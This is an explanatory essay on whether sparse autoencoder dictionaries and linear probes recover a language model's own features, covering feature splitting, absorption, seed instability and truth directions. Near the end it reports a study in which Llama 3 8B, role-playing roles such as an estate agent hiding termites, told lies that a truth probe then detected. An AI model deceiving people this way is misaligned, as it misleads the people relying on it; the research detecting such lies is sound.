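Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and their choice affects which features they find. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features took its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for ordinary text encoded in base64. This is called *feature splitting*. Larger dictionaries can also contain features that smaller ones lack, such as features for particular chemical elements.

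Neither finding rules out a single set of features, since a larger dictionary could add detail to a smaller one without contradicting it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined whether dictionaries are related in this way. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its features don't divide into smaller ones. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

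They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For GPT-2, their threshold for calling two features similar was 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Features at that angle are far from identical, but two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

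Leask and colleagues then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. The reconstruction error should fall if an added feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if the dictionary already has that information, because the sum then counts it twice. Features with similarity below the dividing line mostly reduced the error, and those above it mostly increased it. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them responded to "make sure" and had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the closest feature in the smallest dictionary.

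Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but findings could still be homonomic, since Davidson let physicists add concepts. Larger dictionaries also replace features, which is a bigger problem for that view. Some of their features each resembled several features in a smaller dictionary. For instance, a small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, while a larger one has nine features such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" plus "square" for the same reason that it favours "blegg" over "blue" plus "egg".

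To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the *directions* in a dictionary of 49,152 features. The new autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may leave out some of what makes up a feature like "Einstein".

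Refining a rule with a larger dictionary can therefore require replacing the rule's features, not just adding a condition. A rule about "blue" might have to become three rules, about blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. These might be more accurate than the original, but the larger dictionary would no longer have a single feature for "blue".

### Different random starts

An autoencoder's directions are random before training. If a network has one set of features, two autoencoders that differ only in their random start should find the same features, though perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the language model Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other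 to maximize average similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. In a typical one of nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but making the dictionaries larger reduced it. If larger dictionaries came closer to the network's own features, we would expect them to overlap more.

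Many of the unshared features made sense to people. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted when the feature was active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had only the other dictionary might never think to add a condition about court citations.

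In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all of them, and about 10% in almost none. These figures aren't directly comparable with the lower ones from Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and larger dictionaries and required the encoders to match as well.

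Individually, the features that rarely reappeared changed direction from one dictionary to the next, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. In the same way, two surveyors could describe one flat field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this can happen. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 of them in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different random starts almost always recovered the other 80, but the features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If the same happens in GPT-2, a rule that refers to one of the unstable features would be better stated in terms of the region. That would support the view that precision requires geometry. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

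### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Autoencoders might cause the disagreement between dictionaries, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar problem without them, in networks small enough to search almost completely.

Their first network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they aren't both 1 (AND). Another could check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round.

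A network with just two neurons shows how several interpretations can fit. Suppose the inputs are *a* and *b*, and the network computes

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, 4(a + b) − 3)

output = (5h₁ − 2h₂)/3.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

h₁ stands for OR if any value above 0 means "yes", and for AND if only 2 does. The same choice exists for h₂, so we could say h₁ is OR and h₂ is AND, or the reverse, and both accounts fit the table.

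We can decide between them with an interchange intervention. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, but we give h₁ the value 2, which it has when both inputs are 1. We count any output above 0.5 as 1. If h₁ is OR, the output should still count as 1, because OR is true in both cases. If h₁ is AND, the output should fall to 0. It rises to 2.67, which counts as 1, so h₁ is OR.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two middle layers of three neurons each, and interventions didn't show which of two candidate algorithms it used. They found that 159 mappings of the algorithms' steps onto neurons passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm. Unlike the triviality result of Sutter and colleagues, this didn't require a second neural network to do the mapping. They also found 85 circuits that could compute the function with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average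 of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates.

As the width of the networks' middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation either.

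Some of these circuits may be compatible. A circuit that works alone may be one of several that the network contains, and may not be the one it normally relies on. But the claims that a neuron represents OR and that the same neuron represents AND do conflict. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require researchers to justify leaving out each part of the network that their explanation doesn't mention. It is unclear how far the result applies to language models, which have to use the same neurons for far more tasks.

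### Training for agreement

Dictionaries may disagree because researchers haven't trained them well enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that careful training choices can make dictionaries agree much more. They favour *TopK* autoencoders, which keep only the *k* strongest features for each token instead of penalising the sum of the strengths. In their tests on a language model's activations, matched features from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.80.

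The same average similarity can hide very different shares of recurring features. With an average of 0.80, all the pairs could have a similarity of 0.80, or three-quarters could be identical while the rest had a similarity of only 0.20. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found an average similarity of about 0.90 between dictionaries of different sizes for a network that processes descriptions of molecules, but only 55% to 65% of features met a strict standard for a match.

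Song and colleagues also have a theoretical argument. They adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, if three conditions hold:

- both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations perfectly;
- they use at most *k* features for each activation;
- no two different combinations of *k* or fewer features add up to the same activation.

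The theorem's set of examples is very large. For a dictionary of *d* features with *k* active at a time, it contains *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. With 16 features and three active, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. In an experiment with a dictionary of this size, Song and colleagues needed only 50,000 examples for a TopK autoencoder to reach an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features. An ordinary autoencoder reached 0.63.

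Real dictionaries don't meet the first condition, because they leave reconstruction errors. The third condition fails when three or more features lie in one plane, because one of them is then a combination of two others. Gerasimov and colleagues built their artificial example this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to the features that were unstable in it.

Nor is TopK always the more stable method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with the ordinary penalty, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared several methods on GPT-2. These are their results for dictionaries with about 60 active features per token:

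| Method | Variance explained | Features that almost always recur | Features that almost never recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of *k* at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The amount of agreement depends on the method. The ordinary penalty produced the most agreement but left out the most information. JumpReLU produced more agreement than TopK and did almost as well on reconstruction. More training helped TopK only up to a point, and after 10 billion tokens about 8% of its features still almost never recurred.

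Two newer papers report further gains. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder to its decoder, which made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more alike throughout training. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies a different form of sparse coding to an image model. This method ranked first for agreement whether the researchers matched features by direction or by the images that activated them.

But agreement does not prove that a method has found the network's own features. Researchers could get perfect agreement by giving every autoencoder the same random start. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had done this throughout a widely used collection of dictionaries, and they suspect that it helped other researchers match features across layers in that collection. A method's biases could also produce agreement. If every dictionary trained with a certain penalty contains "blue square",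 the reason may be the penalty more than the network.

### Whether the recurring features are the ones that matter

Perhaps only a dictionary's recurring, or stable, features belong to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found good evidence that these features contribute most to GPT-2's predictions. They removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting text. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still made the predictions far worse than removing the unstable ones.

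Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, whose labels mentioned phrases much more often. As a control, the researchers trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features recurred reliably, although some of their labels still scored well. Recurrence therefore depends on something the network has learned, and a plausible label doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects such learning.

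This is the best reply in defense of a single set of features, and it would be enough for many rough rules, but it is weaker for exact ones. A feature that rarely matters has little effect on average performance, yet it may matter in the rare cases where a rule fails. If a rule fails in 80 of 1,000 texts, the condition that picks out those texts could involve an infrequent feature that appears in only one dictionary. The experiments removed many features at once and measured the average effect, so they don't show how often this happens.

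### Dictionaries as scales of measurement

Dictionaries could also differ without contradicting each other. Davidson made a similar point about interpreting what people say. He accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that several schemes of interpretation can fit all the evidence about a speaker. For example, names might refer to things under one scheme and to the things' shadows under another, where "is tall" means "is the shadow of something tall". Every sentence would be true in the same circumstances under both. Davidson compared such schemes to different scales of measurement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought they differed only in notation, and that meaning is what stays the same between them.

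For example, the formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius to 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first on both scales, so the ratio between the rises is a fact about temperature. But "twice as hot" depends on the scale, because 20 is twice 10 and 68 isn't twice 50.

If researchers can translate a refined rule from one dictionary to another, a finding can be homonomic even though the network has no preferred set of features. If they can't, a rule might be homonomic in one dictionary and heteronomic in another, and Davidson's question would have no answer until someone specified the dictionary.

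For the comparison to hold, a translation fitted on some texts would have to work on new ones. Switching off a feature and switching off its translation would have to change the output in the same way. A translated rule would need the same exceptions as the original. The translation would also have to be fairly short, since a long one could list the exceptions. Dictionaries of different sizes don't fully meet these requirements, because the smaller one may have no way to express something like "make sure".

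Features with similar directions can still differ in other ways. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish features that have the same direction, are active on the same inputs or have the same effect. They prove that two features can have the same direction but never be active on the same inputs, even if the dictionaries they come from both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

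Suppose the base64 feature split into three equal parts that kept its direction. Each part would have a directional similarity of 1 with the original, but a similarity in activity of only √(1/3), or 0.58. Features can also match in activity and effect but differ in direction. If two features with directions (1,0) and (0,1) are always equally active, and later layers use only the sum of the two coordinates, switching off either one has the same effect, even though their directions are at right angles.

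In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) directly measured the effects of removing features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five dictionaries from different random starts. Li removed a feature from one dictionary and recorded the change in the model's output, then removed the matching feature from another dictionary instead. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change. Of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12%, 41% and 70% passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners.

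A feature that fails this test might correspond to several features in the other dictionary, so Li also tried translations that combined features. Even a weighted sum of all the other dictionary's features raised the number of passes only slightly, such as from 1,790 to 1,852 in the setting with the most passes. It rescued at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weak matches in each setting. This is evidence against the idea that the dictionaries differ only in scale, at least for these models and with dictionaries trained on only 4,000 images.

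However, a weighted sum may be too simple a translation. If one dictionary has a "blue square" feature and the other has separate "blue" and "square" features, removing "blue" and "square" everywhere would also affect blue circles and red squares. A better translation would remove them only where both are active, but Li didn't test conditional translations like this.

Comparisons between different networks raise a further problem, because their activation spaces have different axes. Li describes earlier work that trained one dictionary on several image models at once. This makes the models' features line up by design, so it can't show that they would have lined up anyway. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics. Dictionaries for the same network had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of where causal effects were concentrated was stable across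 networks with different random starts. Some properties of a mechanism can therefore stay the same even when the features used to describe it change.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a whole refined rule still holds when translated from one dictionary's features into another's. Researchers could test this with the rule about Paris. They would find conditions in one dictionary that predict the rule's exceptions, translate those conditions into another dictionary, and check whether the translated conditions predict the same exceptions in new texts.

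## Whether exceptions disappear as features are added

Suppose researchers settle on one method of building dictionaries, so they no longer have to translate between rival sets of features. If findings about features are homonomic, a larger dictionary should then leave fewer exceptions unexplained than a smaller one. The evidence is mixed, and one kind of exception becomes more common as dictionaries grow.

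### A feature that misses the word "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and recorded its activations on each word. They trained a probe for each letter, then looked for the dictionary feature whose direction was closest to the probe's.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", activated instead.

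Feature 1085 also carried the information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as strong, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than switching off any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the part of feature 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

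Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Because "short" always starts with S, an autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by building "starts with S" into its "short" feature. The general "starts with S" feature must then stay inactive on "short", or the sum would include the first letter twice. The sparsity penalty favours "blegg" over "blue" plus "egg" for the same reason.

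Researchers reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered them all perfectly. When one occurred only in the presence of another, more general feature, the autoencoder's version of the general feature did not activate wherever the specific one was present. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature depends on another in this way.

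Absorption, unlike feature splitting, leaves gaps in a feature that nobody would guess from its label. When one dictionary split a feature into one for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l, a researcher who knew about both could use them together without missing much. Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature has clearly taken its place.

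### When a list of exceptions is a refinement

Each of these exceptions can be stated in terms of features. For example, feature 6510 is active on words that start with S, unless feature 1085 is active. If another feature absorbs the letter for "snake", researchers can add that feature to the rule. The rule is therefore homonomic if Davidson's definition is taken literally.

If a physicist wrote that dropped objects fall 4.9 metres in the first second, except for feathers, tissue paper and dandelion seeds, the list of exceptions wouldn't refine the rule much. The condition that air resistance is negligible is better because it covers objects that nobody has dropped yet.

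The description-length test from Dennett's dot pictures leads to the same conclusion. Suppose feature 6510 is inactive on 40 out of 1,000 words that start with S, and each of the 40 has its own feature. Picking out the 40 words takes about 240 bits, while naming 40 features in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 560 bits, so the list of words is shorter. Neither list helps predict whether the next word that starts with S will be an exception.

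A shorter repair is to multiply each active feature's strength by how far its direction points towards "S", then add up the results. With invented strengths, feature 6510 might contribute 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on an ordinary word, and feature 1085 might contribute 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 on "short". A rule that the model answers "S" when the total is above 1 covers both words, and it would cover a newly absorbed word without a new condition.

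This repair uses the angles between directions, which are geometric facts, but the total is just a reading along the one direction the probe found. That direction is a feature in the sense used here, even though the dictionary has no clean entry for it. The exceptions therefore come from the dictionary, and a rule about the network's own "starts with S" direction might not have them. However, researchers found that direction by deciding in advance to look for first letters, and for a property nobody has thought of, they have only the incomplete dictionary.

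### What stays in the reconstruction error

An absorbed feature is still in the dictionary, though in the wrong place, whereas the reconstruction error contains what the dictionary leaves out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 150,000 activations to fit a linear formula that predicts the error from the activation, then tested the formula on another 97,000.

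A linear formula should predict the error well if the dictionary is merely missing some features. For instance, if a dictionary has the direction (1,0) but not (0,1), the activation (2,0.5) leaves the error (0,0.5), and (1,0.3) leaves (0,0.3). The formula "set the first number to zero" gives both errors exactly.

The formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A similar formula for the error's squared length predicted more, between 70% and 95%. So the error is far from random, and much of it looks like features that a larger dictionary could learn.

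Engels and colleagues call the rest of the error *nonlinear error*, because no linear formula predicts it. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed about constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active features per token held fixed, while the linear part shrank. In other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat, though the researchers had fewer dictionaries to compare there. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

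Engels and colleagues tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error really differ by training a new autoencoder on each. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Leaving out the nonlinear part damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it can't be dismissed as harmless noise.

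They also tried to reduce the nonlinear part of the unexplained variance. A slower, more careful way of choosing feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Features from earlier parts of the network worked better, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part. This matters for Davidson's question because an error that depends on other features can in principle be described in terms of them.

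Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested that possibility more directly by predicting a dictionary's error from the strengths of its own features. He suggests this might work because a network may store facts about combinations of features that no single feature captures. For example, "surprise" means something different beside "birthday" than beside "diagnosis". In one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, the prediction reduced the error by 23%. However, about 95% of the improvement came from weighted sums of the features, and only about 5% from combinations like the one in his example. An autoencoder's decoder already computes a weighted sum, so much of the improvement may only mean that the original decoder was poorly fitted. The experiment also covered only one model.

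### How a curve could use up a dictionary

Dictionaries might also stop improving because new features go to the wrong places. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as an allocation problem in which each extra dictionary entry goes wherever it reduces the loss most.

If every property is simply present or absent, each needs only one entry, and a larger dictionary keeps finding rarer properties. But many entries can divide a circle or other curve into finer and finer pieces. For example, a curve might matter for 20% of tokens, while a rare property occurs in one token in 100,000. If one more entry for the curve reduces the average loss on its tokens by only 0.001, it reduces the average loss across all tokens by 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.0002. If an entry for the rare property reduces the loss on its tokens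 from 1 to 0.1, the average across all tokens falls by only 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009. The curve therefore gets the new entry, even if it already has hundreds.

Whether this goes on indefinitely depends on two rates. Let the *i*th most common feature occur with a frequency proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and let the loss on a curve with *n* entries be proportional to *n* to the power −β. A small β means that extra entries keep helping, though only slowly. When β is smaller than α, the number of features found by a dictionary of *N* entries grows as

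N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one of the researchers' simulations, where the most common feature was a curve and all the others were simple, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

The strongest evidence against this worry comes from the same researchers. In their simplest artificial curves, every point was the same distance from the centre. In real networks a feature's strength also varies, so they spread the points over a range of distances. The autoencoders then stopped adding entries after about two per dimension, which for a circle means four, pointing up, down, left and right. In a real model, a dictionary that cut up a curve very finely would have many entries pointing in nearly the same direction as a neighbour, and in Gemma 2 2B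 few did. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries have the problem. If so, a dictionary whose entries can be curves might fix it.

### Exact accounts with error nodes

Circuit tracing follows the links between transcoder features on one prompt, and its diagram includes whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce as a separate error term. Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer model without this correction, replacing its MLP blocks with their largest transcoder for it, which had 10 million features. The altered model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because they had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Agreement improved as transcoders grew, as predicted by a homonomic view, on which findings about features can be made precise in terms of features.

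Error nodes make the match exact, but only for one prompt at a time. For example, a "say Austin" feature might need a total input of 2 to be active. If other features supply 1.3 and the error nodes supply 0.9, the feature is active, but a rule based only on features would predict that it is inactive.

The resulting rule is exact, but it uses both features and error nodes. Researchers can trace the "Texas" feature back to "Dallas" and then to a word in the prompt, but they cannot trace an error node back to anything because no arrows lead into it.

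The exact match is also not evidence that the features are the right ones. A dictionary with no features would give the same match, because the error nodes would then carry the whole output of every MLP block. The relevant tests are how much of the MLP blocks' output the features account for and whether the original model responds to interventions as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. They published successful cases, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder lacked those features or the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

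The quarter is therefore not an estimate of how many findings are homonomic. Some diagrams fail because of errors, and others because the method treats attention as fixed. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on where the model attended, which the diagram doesn't show and wouldn't show with a larger dictionary.

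### Features compared with raw activations

If a dictionary contained the properties a network uses, its features should detect those properties well in new data. Researchers can test this by training one classifier on feature strengths and another on the activations. The strengths are computed from the activations, so they contain no extra information, but they might make the right pattern easier to find, especially when examples are scarce or the new data differ from the training data.

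*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) makes this comparison on a large collection of datasets. Features sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Features also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading correlations, until the researchers found simple methods that did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team describes being misled several times by apparent advantages that disappeared when they compared features with a stronger method. They add that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

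Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on a different kind of request. Classifiers based on dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes. The team announced in 2025 that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result. Lewis Smith, the first author, is also the critic who named the strong feature hypothesis.

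These results are stronger evidence against dictionaries than against features. A linear probe reads a single direction, so its success is evidence that the network stores the property as a direction, as it did with first letters. Absorption could explain part of the gap, since a "harmful request" feature that did not activate on particular kinds of harm would be a poor detector.

Defenders of dictionaries can also reply that detection is the wrong test. Training a probe requires choosing a property and collecting examples of it first, but someone who wants to know why the Paris rule fails in 80 texts doesn't yet know which property to look for. A dictionary can provide candidates. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is consistent with this reply, since it allows that dictionaries may be useful for other tasks.

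*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports a more encouraging result. It describes a classifier that examines the structure of attribution graphs and predicts which steps in a model's written reasoning are wrong. The internal description therefore predicts exceptions to the rule that the model reasons correctly. But the signs of error differed greatly between kinds of task, so a general rule might need a separate condition for each kind.

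### An immature method or an open vocabulary

The part that dictionaries keep leaving out may consist of further features that current methods fail to find, or the vocabulary of features may be open, as Davidson thought the vocabulary of psychology was.

A persistent remainder doesn't by itself favour the second reading, because current methods leave a remainder even when the set of features is known to be complete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The autoencoders in Chanin and colleagues' artificial example also went wrong, although every feature was a direction. But these failures on artificial data don't show that real networks have a complete set of features to find.

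More informative evidence would come from counting exceptions to a particular rule. Most of these studies measured average error instead. Researchers could take the 40 held-out exceptions to the Paris rule and count how many each dictionary accounts for, with a fixed limit on the number of added conditions. These invented results show what each reading would predict:

| Dictionary | Exceptions explained if the method is immature | Exceptions explained if the vocabulary is open |
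|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | 15 | 15 |
| 130,000 features | 22 | 18 |
| 1 million features | 27 | 19 |
| 1 million features, with a method that prevents absorption | 37 | 20 |

The last row matters because a plateau within one method could be due to absorption or to curves that use up the dictionary. The plateau that Engels and colleagues found could have either cause, since it came from dictionaries that were all trained in much the same way.

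Researchers could also examine the remaining exceptions by finding two texts that have almost the same feature strengths but that the model answers differently. They would then run the model on one text with the reconstruction error from the other. If the answer changes, the cause is in the error, and they could check which part of it is responsible. A direction that is responsible in many texts and responds to something recognisable is a missing feature and belongs in the next dictionary. If every pair of texts needs a different direction, adding a few features will not remove the exceptions.

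Even then, the exceptions might have no short description in any vocabulary. To show that a finding is heteronomic, researchers would need to account for the remaining exceptions in other terms, such as a fact about the weights that predicts them in texts not yet examined. The spacing of the neurons' preferred angles predicted the errors of the network that adds modulo 59, but that network has one MLP layer and one task.

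## Whether a refined finding holds on new cases: the search for a truth direction

Researchers have repeatedly revised the finding that a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and these revisions show what repairing it has required. Most of the research uses settled facts that the model has probably learned, such as where a city is, so few of the finding's failures come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

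### A classifier that failed on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave a language model true and false statements about subjects such as animals, inventors and chemical elements. They recorded the activation that each statement produced at one layer, then trained a small neural network to tell the true statements from the false ones by their activations. The network was highly accurate, which suggested that the language model represents whether a statement is true.

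Their statements didn't include negations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they report that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing, even when the classifier had trained on other negated sentences. They concluded that the classifier had learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the original data.

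Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that this something could be a feature for close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". Such a feature would be active on both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China". The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability a model gives its text also reverses under negation. In a large model, this correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for the negated versions, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is not in".

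### One direction in larger models

Marks and Tegmark looked for a single direction in three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Their preferred method was to subtract one average from another:

truth direction = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements.

They often trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that the effects of features like close association would tend to cancel out. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and their opposites, classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. In the middle-sized model, true and false statements with "larger than" separated along the opposite direction to those with "smaller than", but in the largest model both kinds separated along the same direction.

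They also tested whether the direction affects the output. They added it to the activation for a false translation, asked the model to label the statement true or false, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model treats the statement like a true one). In the middle-sized model, a direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. An ordinary probe that classified the translations about equally well scored 0.33 and 0.52. But a large effect doesn't show that a direction represents truth, because a direction that separated likely text from unlikely text, with no facts involved, scored 0.70 and 0.54.

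This repair is still stated in terms of features, since it replaced one pattern in the activations with a simpler one. The condition that the model must be large enough isn't about features, but it limits which networks the rule covers and doesn't make an exception within any of them.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They describe the activation for a statement as

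activation ≈ average for the topic + τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P.

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, **t**_G, always points from false to true. The other direction, **t**_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

Suppose the topic average is zero, **t**_G is (1,0) and **t**_P is (0,1). The four kinds of statement then have these activations:

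| Statement | Activation | Reading along (1,1) | Reading along (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1,−1) | −2 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1,−1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1,1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1,1), which perfectly separates true affirmative statements from false ones but can't separate true negated statements from false ones at all. The general direction separates true from false for both kinds of statement.

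In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements almost perfectly. A classifier based on it correctly labelled about 94% of statements on topics left out of its training. It also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. Bürger and colleagues then had the model play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. They selected 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers from its replies. The classifier sorted 94% of these correctly, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe.

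Moving to two directions is the clearest homonomic refinement of this finding. The old rule failed on negated statements. A second direction accounts for those failures, even on topics the researchers hadn't used to find it, without any need to list the negated sentences or describe the weights. But Bürger and colleagues didn't intervene on the two directions, so they didn't test whether both affect the output. They also found that they could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both directions, but what remained didn't work for other topics. The model therefore seems to have narrower features that accompany truth on a single subject.

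### Layers, counting and instructions

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities gave higher readings to false negated statements than to true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

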